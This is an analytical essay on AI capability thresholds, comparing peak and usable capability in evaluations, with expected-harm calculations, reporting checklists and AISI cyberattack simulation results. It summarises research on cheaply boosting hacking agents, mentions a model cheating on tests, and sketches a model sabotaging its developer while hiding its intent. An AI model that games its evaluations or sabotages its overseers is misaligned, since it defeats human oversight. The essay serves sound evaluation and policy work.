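Meeting this threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy lists measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do, including ambitious research on security, better tests of its own safeguards, and logs of all critical development work, which AI will search for signs of sabotage or theft. The company also plans to report on these measures and have at least one outside expert review the reports. A separate list sets out stronger measures for the industry as a whole, which Anthropic does not commit to taking on its own.

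The policy requires a delay in only a few situations. One is when Anthropic has built or will soon build a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. In that case it must delay as necessary until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, unless it loses its lead. Another is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. On 10 November, the company was still evaluating what its determination implied.

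On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Since April, the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause whenever it thinks fit, whether or not it has met a threshold. A pause on general release is also narrower than a pause on development, and the threshold for automated research mostly concerns what happens inside the company before any release.

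## Whether thresholds should rest on peak or usable capability

In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated research. The decision called for extra safety measures inside the company and served as a public warning about the pace of AI progress. The same figure may not suit both purposes. A developer could publish a model's peak capability as a warning but choose its safeguards based on what likely attackers could do with the model.

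Publishing a test result takes little effort and leaves readers free to decide how to respond, whereas safeguards start to hinder legitimate users as soon as they take effect.

### Which figure to publish

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* gives a good reason to publish peak results early. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, but once one model has reached a given level of capability, that level soon becomes cheaper to reach. Toner calls the interval before the capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". If a model could help a novice attack a power grid, for example, grid operators could use the interval to improve their defences, but only if they knew about the capability. The earliest evidence of it will often be an expensive result that few people could repeat.

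A report that gave only usable capability might contain no warning of a break-in that is far beyond an amateur's budget today but may be affordable within a year or two.

The main argument against publishing peaks is that readers mistake them for everyday ability. The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview shows how this can happen. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

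Everyday results were more modest. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks had a false positive rate of about 30% with Mythos and two similar models. The lead developer of Curl, an open-source program, said Mythos had found one minor bug in Curl's code and produced several false positives.

Both accounts can be true. False positives waste a defender's time, but an attacker can often try each supposed flaw and keep the ones that work. Palo Alto's false-positive rate also fell after the company trained the model on the environment it was searching, so extra effort brought usable capability closer to the peak.

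Publishing both figures, as the US War Department did for its airmen in 1943, would guard against misreading in either direction. A developer deciding on safeguards cannot compromise in this way, because it must either add them or not.

### The case for acting on usable capability

A capability does harm only if someone, or the model itself, can use it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. They found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly considered whether a model could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was. This can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind also considers what a model offers a particular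 attacker, and expects thresholds to change as society adapts.

The best reply is that nobody can estimate the likelihood well. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that past incidents provide little data, and that a company has an incentive to produce a low estimate if a high one would delay a release. They therefore recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions. A company would still have to think about likelihood, but it would do so before it had a particular model to release.

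Another argument for usable capability is the downside of acting too early. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. People asking about their own lab results could lose access to the better model. In August, an improved filter cut these diversions by about 85%, although professional biology research remained largely blocked.

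Anthropic defends the original filter by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Its tests also indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon. The serious drawbacks therefore came mostly from the filter's imprecision, and a threshold based on usable capability might have required the same filter.

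Restrictions can also weaken defences. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published after US limits led to the sudden shutdown of Fable 5 in June, pointed out that the same tools can help both attackers and defenders. The harms counted against a safeguard should include any attacks that defenders would have prevented with the model.

Early alarms may also make later ones less credible. *The Lemoine Effect*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning about superhuman AI, argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early. Others rightly dismiss it, then struggle to take the same concern seriously once the technology has improved. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient.

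*How much should the ideal person cry wolf?*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that false alarms can be worth accepting. If a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. But a commenter objects that the shepherd's neighbours may consider an attack only ten times as bad. They would stop responding if fewer than one alarm in ten was real, so nobody would help during a real attack.

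Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* adds that a run of false alarms does not show that the danger has passed. Its author admits making that mistake on another subject. Listeners therefore have good reason to stay alert, but they may still stop paying attention.

Anthropic's experience resembles that of the shepherd and the neighbours. When it announced its revised policy in February 2026, the company reported that it had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It added safeguards in doubtful cases, as with Claude Opus 4, and the burden on the company was reasonable. But the uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. A developer can therefore justify its own precautions with evidence that would not persuade anyone else to act. It also risks less credibility by saying that it could not rule out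 a danger than by announcing that the danger is real.

### The case for acting on peak capability

An attacker is not limited to the evaluator's budget. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent without help from experts or a stronger model. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on 36 hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The basic agent solved an average of 58% of them in a single attempt.

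Wei and colleagues tried five kinds of improvement:

- making more attempts at each puzzle
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its instructions after a failure
- training the model on its own successful runs
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow.

Rewriting the instructions worked best of these methods. It raised performance by more than 40%, to over 81% of the puzzles, with eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, costing less than $36. Part of the gain came from a change in scoring, which now counted a puzzle as solved even if the agent had failed several times first. That is a reasonable way to count for an attacker who needs only one success.

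The best reply is that attackers often cannot try again under the same conditions. Wei and colleagues separate targets that an attacker can reset or copy from targets that change with each attempt, and they count only one attempt for the second kind. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like. But a login page may lock the account after several failures, and a company may block an intruder's address.

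Even so, an attacker may be able to rehearse. Wei and colleagues describe how the attacker could gather information about a target, build a copy of it and improve the agent on the copy before attacking the real system. Training on just 33 successful runs improved their agent's results on new puzzles. But rehearsal takes more resources than repeated attempts, and a copy may lack the real target's defences.

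More money may also help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), agents' success on offensive hacking challenges rose steadily with spending, while the strongest models nearly reached their best results on defensive investigations within about 20 tool calls. The offensive and defensive tasks came from different benchmarks, so this is only weak evidence about real attackers and defenders.

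Falling prices are another reason to act on peak capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes an "access effect", in which the developer with the most computing power reaches a capability first and others follow as computation becomes more efficient. A safeguard that looks unnecessary at today's prices may therefore be needed next year.

But a developer that controls access to its model can add the safeguard next year. For now, it only needs to guard against what attackers could afford before its next review. This reply fails if the developer has published the weights or someone has stolen them, because nobody can recall them. It also fails for information users already have, such as a workable method for making a toxin.

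Finally, measured peaks are often too low, as in AISI's hacking tests. A developer that then lowers its estimate further to allow for the limits of ordinary users may underestimate the danger twice. But it can correct for a weak test by improving the elicitation, raising the budget or leaving a safety margin, without assuming that every user can reach the peak.

### A rule for adding safeguards

A simple rule makes these arguments easier to weigh. A developer should add safeguards when the probability of the harm a model enables, multiplied by the size of that harm, exceeds the cost of the safeguards.

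Let *aᵢ* be the chance that user *i* attempts an attack before the next test, *sᵢ* the chance of success with the model and *bᵢ* the chance of success without it. If one successful attack does harm *H* and the safeguards cost *C*, the rule is to add them when:

H × [a₁(s₁ − b₁) + a₂(s₂ − b₂) + …] > C

This version assumes that the safeguards prevent all of the added harm. If they prevent only 80% of it, the left-hand side has to be multiplied by 0.8. The rule also leaves out the possibility that more people will attempt attacks because of the model, which would raise *aᵢ*.

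The subtraction matters because a model is not responsible for attacks that would have succeeded without it. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Suppose a model can help someone shut down a chain of hospitals, causing $1 billion in harm. The next test is six months away, and a hobbyist, a criminal group and a state might each want to use the model.

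| User | Budget | Chance of trying | Success without the model | Success with the model | Added probability of harm | Expected added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $500 | 50% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | $1 million |
| Criminal group | $100,000 | 50% | 2% | 12% | 5% | $50 million |
| State | $50 million | 2% | 60% | 65% | 0.1% | $1 million |

The expected added harm is $52 million. Blocking suspicious requests would cost $20 million over the six months, including the work legitimate security researchers would lose, while withholding the model would cost $300 million. Under the rule, the developer should release the model and block suspicious requests.

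The next table shows what the developer would decide if it based the calculation on other figures. The table treats the state's 65% success rate as the model's peak.

| Success rates used | Expected added harm | Block requests for $20 million? | Withhold the model for $300 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hobbyist's, ignoring the others | $1 million | No | No |
| Each user's own | $52 million | Yes | No |
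| The criminal group's for the hobbyist too | $111 million | Yes | No |
| The peak for everyone | $641 million | Yes | Yes |

Testing only under the hobbyist's conditions would leave the hospitals exposed to the criminal group. Assuming everyone can reach the peak would overstate the expected harm twelvefold and keep the model from all its legitimate users. Basing the threshold on the criminal group's success rate leads to the same decisions as the full calculation, though it overstates what the hobbyist could do.

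A threshold should therefore rest on usable capability, meaning what the strongest plausible user could do with the model under their own conditions before the next test. A user is plausible if leaving them out could change the decision. The state has the most money, but it seldom attacks hospitals and hardly needs the model, so leaving it out does not change the decision.

A single test under the conditions of the strongest plausible user also covers weaker users, who can generally do no better with the same model. But expected harm also depends on how many weaker users there are. Fifty hobbyists like the one in the table would together add $50 million in expected harm, as much as the criminal group.

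The rule applies to each safeguard separately. If blocking requests prevents 80% of the added harm, about $10 million of harm remains, which is far too little to justify withholding the model as well. A very cheap measure, such as keeping better records of suspicious requests, might still be worthwhile.

### How far ahead to look

Prices can fall before the next test. If they fall 13-fold a year, the average in Roodman and Bye's data, then in six months a group with $100,000 could buy what costs about $360,000 today. The developer should therefore test with $360,000 if the next test is six months away, or $1.3 million if it is a year away. These figures are probably too high for any one model, because much of the fall in prices comes from newer models, which should have their own tests.

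The developer also has to count help the model gives before the next test, even if the resulting harm comes later. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might be a convenient period for assessing AI risks, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. If the developer counted only harm that occurred within the period, it would leave out a project that long.

Regular tests do not give complete protection either. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of testing for dangerous capabilities over time and used simulations to show how such testing can miss them. If a developer might miss a new capability at the next test, it should look further ahead than the date of that test.

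### When the relevant figure approaches the peak

The strongest plausible user may be a state. Suppose the state in the example has only a 5% chance of success without the model, instead of 60%, and a 5% chance of trying, instead of 2%. The model then adds 60 percentage points to the state's chance of success, and the expected added harm from the state alone is $30 million, which is enough to justify blocking requests. The developer would then have to test with about $50 million and a team of experts, and the result may be close to the model's peak capability.

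A larger harm has a similar effect. If a successful attack did $100 billion in damage, the state in the original table would add $100 million of expected harm, even though its chance of causing that harm through the model was still only 0.1%. When the potential harm is catastrophic, a developer should rarely leave out a capable user just because that user is unlikely to act.

Publishing a model's weights also moves the relevant figure closer to peak capability. The developer can no longer add safeguards after the next test, so it has to consider everyone who might use the model over the following years, with better scaffolds and cheaper computation. Redwood Research points out that no test team can match all those users.

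In some threat models, the danger comes from the AI itself. A model sabotaging its developer's research would have the developer's tools, data and computing budget. These may be among the best available, so the test should use similar resources. The model may also have less freedom to experiment than an outside attacker, because a failed attempt at sabotage could reveal its intentions.

Usable capability stays well below the peak when the developer controls access, tests often and can recognise repeated attempts at misuse. The gap also stays wide when the user has little skill and the task gives slow or unclear feedback, as laboratory work often does.

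### Who chooses the conditions

An "effective" figure can change even when the model doesn't. Raising the assumed speed of the target from 200 to 500 mph lowered the estimated ceiling of the German 88 mm gun by 5,300 feet. A developer that wants to release a model can lower the model's figure in a similar way, by changing the assumed attacker.

In the hospital example, the developer could claim that the criminal group had a 9% chance of success without the model, instead of 2%. The expected added harm would fall from $52 million to $17 million, and the rule would no longer call for blocking requests. Lowering the assumed chance that the group would try from 50% to 15% would have the same effect. An outsider would struggle to disprove either assumption.

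The number of attempts is just as easy to adjust. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 51% chance in fourteen. If a policy sets the threshold at 50%, the developer can stay below it by assuming that attackers stop after ten attempts.

Critics can choose convenient conditions too. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* discusses a paper by the security company AISLE that sceptics cited as evidence that Mythos was nothing special. In AISLE's tests, many cheaper open models identified the same vulnerabilities Mythos had found. But these models had detailed help, including which parts of the code to examine and a description of the flaw to look for. The result is relevant to an attacker who already has that information, but it does not show that the cheaper models could have found the flaws without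 it.

Even honest companies may assume different attackers. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk about these policies, notes that some hacking thresholds concern people with little technical skill, while others may concern a terrorist or hacking group.

Setting the conditions before the test would make it harder to adjust them to fit the result. Koessler and colleagues also suggest having separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack, so that no person can easily steer the final figure, and having regulators check the estimates. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a useful standard: several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold.

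Relying on peak capability would not remove the problem, because a developer can make a half-hearted attempt at elicitation and call the result a peak. But any outsider with access to the model can refute that claim by getting a better result. A usable figure also depends on assumptions that no one can check by testing the model, such as how much money a criminal group has. A developer that uses such a figure should therefore at least publish its assumptions, so that others can repeat the calculation with different ones.

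### How little anyone knows about attackers

A more basic objection is that nobody knows enough about likely attackers to choose the conditions, even in good faith. The budgets of criminal groups, for example, are not public. Anthropic has also found that trials with real people can come too late, because more powerful models are available by the time they end. On this view, measuring peak capability would be safer than guessing about users.

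A peak test, like a test of usable capability, requires the evaluator to choose a budget, a scaffold, a number of attempts and a level of human help. A hacking test that stops at 50 million tokens measures what a user could do with about $10 per attempt, and calling the result the model's peak hides that assumption. No test can cover every feasible setup, so evaluators still have to choose whether to disclose the conditions they used.

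A developer may not need to know the conditions precisely. In the hospital example, the hobbyist and the state together add $2 million of expected harm, so blocking requests is worthwhile if the criminal group adds more than $18 million. There is a 50% chance that the group tries, so to add that much, the model has to raise the group's chance of success by more than 3.6 percentage points. The estimate was 10 points, so it could be more than double the true figure without changing the decision.

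If performance levels off at $500, the criminal group gains almost nothing by spending more, and the developer doesn't need to know whether the group has $50,000 or $500,000. But if performance is still rising steeply with spending, a mistake about the attacker's budget could reverse the decision. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and steps until the results stop improving, and showing that they have. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on the same principle.

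In that case, the size of the harm should determine how cautious to be. If an attack would cause $1 billion in harm, blocking requests at a cost of $20 million is worthwhile if the model raises the chance of an attack by more than 2 percentage points. If the harm would be $100 billion, an increase of just over 0.02 percentage points is enough. Nobody can confidently estimate probabilities that small, so a developer facing a possible catastrophe has good reason to act on the highest credible test result, at least when the safeguard is affordable. This reasoning is less convincing for very expensive measures, because it could justify almost any restriction based on a guess.

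Governments could reduce some of the uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about the number, abilities and motives of malicious actors. A regulator could specify the attacker's budget, skills and likely number of attempts, and leave the developer to run the test. The developer would no longer choose the test conditions that determine whether it can release its model.

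## A report that states both figures

A reader can interpret a result only if the report gives the test conditions next to it, no matter who chose them. Without those conditions, the reader is no better off than an airman in 1943 who relied on the US War Department's undefined "effective ceilings".

### What a reader needs to know

Eight items would let a reader of a capability claim judge how far to rely on it.

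| Item | What evaluators should state |
|---|---|
| Task and threat model | What the model had to do, and which user and harm the test represents |
| Elicitation effort | The scaffold, any further training, the time specialists spent on the setup, and whether safeguards were on |
| Budget | Tokens, money and hours allowed per attempt |
| Success rate | Numbers of successes and attempts, the confidence interval and the scoring rule |
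| Surroundings | How the test differed from the real setting |
| Human help | Each point at which a person stepped in |
| Shape of the curve | Whether performance was still rising when the budget ran out |
| Retesting | A date after which readers should stop relying on the result |

The elicitation effort and the shape of the curve indicate how far the result may fall short of peak capability. Most of the other items are reference conditions for usable capability.

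Evaluators should give the budget in money as well as tokens. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also an open model.

They should also give the number of attempts, not just a percentage. Three successes in ten attempts and 300 in 1,000 are both 30%, but the true rate could be from about 11% to 60% in the first case and from 27% to 33% in the second. The cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol showed that the scoring rule matters as much. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators with the same scoring rule might still get different results.

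A retest date is necessary because a result can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Prices fall, people find better scaffolds, and other models catch up. AISI found that leading open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tests. A claim that only a few restricted models can do something may therefore be wrong within half a year.

### What existing guidance covers

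STREAM, a checklist for developers who publish test results, is the closest thing to a standard list. Its designers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A developer that follows it explains what each test measures, how it ran the test and how the results informed its decisions. These explanations cover the threat model, the elicitation and the success rate. Reed and colleagues (2025) argue in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that more detailed public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests.

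The first version of STREAM covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks. Answering a list of biology questions can't set off alarms and rarely involves human help, so anyone reporting on a hacking agent would have to add items on alarms and human help.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also concentrated on benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide, AI 800-2, which aims to make such tests more valid, transparent and reproducible. The Princeton University researchers were responding to this draft.

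A second NIST document, AI 800-3, recommends a statistical method for measuring the uncertainty of scores. The method estimates the difficulty of the questions along with the ability of the models, and the document illustrates it with 22 models on three benchmarks. In many cases the method measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. But the method needs many different tasks, so it would be little help with repeated runs on a single simulated network.

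The Frontier Model Forum's report covers hacking and autonomous AI research as well as weapons. It says that a valid assessment needs proper elicitation, consistent procedures across models, suitable controls and baselines, and an analysis that allows for statistical uncertainty and context. Developers also need to distinguish what a model cannot do from what it refuses to do. The budget is not a separate item in this list, although it could come under elicitation or procedure. The report also discusses when developers should run tests, but readers cannot tell from that discussion how long they can rely on a published result.

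*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends stating the purpose of an evaluation and the context of use it is meant to inform. This comes close to requiring reference conditions.

AISI gives the clearest advice on the budget. It recommends publishing capability curves, especially if performance may still be rising. Some developers already do something similar. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) shows how performance changes with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does, instead of giving a single score. To compare such a curve with AISI's, a reader would also need to know how many tokens the model used at each level of effort.

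Some of the eight items may be too dangerous to publish in full. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* suggests publishing a study's main findings and limitations, but sharing fully specified threat models and descriptions of model enhancements only within trusted networks. A developer could follow this advice and still publish the scale of its assumptions and its work, for example that the imagined attacker has a science degree and $500, and that two specialists spent three weeks on the scaffold.

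### The Last Ones

AISI's results on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, can serve as a worked example. The attack has 32 steps, from initial exploration to full takeover, and involves about 20 computers. The agent starts with access to the network but no passwords.

AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gives results at different token budgets. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (released in August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. A 59% improvement would take Opus 4.6 to 15.6 steps, close to the average of 16 that AISI reported for it in April at 100 million tokens.

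The number of steps can make a model look closer to finishing than it is. The best run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. But those steps made up only about six (43%) of the 14 hours that AISI then thought a human expert would need. On these figures, the expert would average 16 minutes on each of the first 22 steps and 48 minutes on each of the last ten. The human time is uncertain, since AISI estimated about 20 hours for the whole attack in later posts.

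No model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported a success rate of zero for every model.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten runs. A later version completed it in six, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Another Decoder article gives the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The most recent figures are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), which AISI wrote with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

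| Model | Completed runs out of ten | 95% confidence interval | Average steps | Most tokens per completion, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0% to 28% | 16 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 | 11% to 60% | 22 | 333 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 6% to 51% | | 500 million |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 | 31% to 83% | | 167 million |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 2% to 40% | 17 | 1 billion |
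| Best result cited in July | 7 | 40% to 89% | | 143 million |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula. If *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96, the limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

An exact method gives somewhat wider limits, such as 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, so evaluators should also name the method they used.

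With so few runs, Mythos Preview's improvement from three completions to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and completed nine of the twenty runs between them, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time.

The last column shows the limit of 100 million tokens divided by the success rate. This is an upper bound on the average number of tokens used per completion, because a successful run may finish before the limit. If every successful run took 30 million tokens and every failed run used all 100 million, the average per completion would be 263 million tokens for the April version of Mythos Preview and 97 million for the later one.

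The cost in dollars is less certain. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model. At that price, a full run would cost about $425. A completion would cost at most about $1,400 with the April version or $700 with the later one.

The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones. It had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the models were not penalized for setting off alerts. Its designers had also built in a route for an attack. The models started inside the network, whereas a real attacker would first have to get in. For the July assessment, AISI and CAISI also switched off the system-level safeguards on the US models, which members of the public cannot do.

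### A harder network

AISI has since built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security controls and no planted route. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The 95% intervals for these perfect scores still extend down to 76% and 74%, respectively.

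GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The newest models therefore did not need the planted route to succeed. But AISI again tested them with their hacking safeguards off, and Zero Energy had no security team to respond to an attack. According to Thesis9, the network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so it offered fewer ways in but also less to search. A setup mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

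The Zero Energy results can also give different impressions depending on which figure is reported. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run helps a defender judge how little warning there might be, while the median better indicates what an attacker should expect to spend.

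### One result written two ways

A headline about AISI's tests of Mythos Preview might read:

> Claude Mythos Preview can take over a company's network on its own.

The model took over a simulated network, but a reader would probably imagine a real company with alarms and security staff. A headline that the later version "fails to take over an undefended network four times in ten" would be just as accurate, but would make it sound harmless.

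A statement of both figures, written in mid-2026, could have read:

> Claude Mythos Preview can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network without human help. In April its performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens per run, so its peak capability is probably higher than these tests show. A user with access to a small, weakly defended network and 100 million tokens per attempt could expect the latest version to succeed about 60% of the time (6 of 10 runs, 95% interval 31% to 83%). On average, each success would take at most 167 million tokens. An earlier version succeeded in 3 of 10 runs (11% to 60%). The test network had a planted attack route, no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts, so these results do not show whether the model could attack a well-defended company. Only about 50 companies have access to the model.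 A retest is due by August 2026.

The first paragraph gives a lower bound on peak capability, and the second gives usable capability with its reference conditions. The statement is short enough for the summary of a longer report, but it doesn't describe the elicitation effort. AISI's April announcement gives the budget and the number of runs, but not how much work went into the prompts and scaffold. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a determined attacker could easily do better.

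The August date would not have been too early. In July, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten runs, and Moonshot AI planned to publish the model's weights by the end of that month. Once the weights were public, limiting Mythos Preview to about 50 companies could no longer keep this capability from everyone else.

### What remains a matter of judgement

Even with a complete list of conditions, the evaluator still has decisions to make, such as which success rate to put first. The statement uses 6 in 10 because that is the later version's rate. An evaluator who thought the two versions were equally capable could combine their runs, which would give 9 in 20, or 45%, with an interval of 26% to 66%. That narrower interval would be misleading if the later version was better.

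The confidence interval also covers only random variation between repeated runs on this one network. It does not account for the differences between The Last Ones and a real company, which could matter much more. The table shows how a 60% success rate would fall if each of the 32 steps had some chance of alerting defenders who then stopped the attack, and the model made no effort to avoid detection.

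| Chance of being caught at each step | Chance of getting through all 32 steps undetected | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 2% | 52% | 31% |
| 5% | 19% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% |

AISI's results do not show which row is closest to a real company. That depends on the company's defences, and a model that knew it could be caught might act more cautiously. An evaluator can publish a table like this one, but a reader who needs a single figure has to judge how good the defenders are.

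Estimating how much higher the peak might be also takes judgement, because a curve still rising at the limit does not show where it will level off. An evaluator could extend the curve to 200 million tokens with some confidence, but an estimate for a billion would be close to a guess. AISI is working on ways to forecast results at high token budgets from runs with smaller ones.

The retest date depends on a forecast too. In November 2025, AISI estimated that hacking ability was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. An evaluator who had used the November estimate to set the retest date would have set it too late. A sensible precaution is to name events that would bring the date forward, such as a new version of the model, a large fall in price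 or the release of a comparable model's weights.
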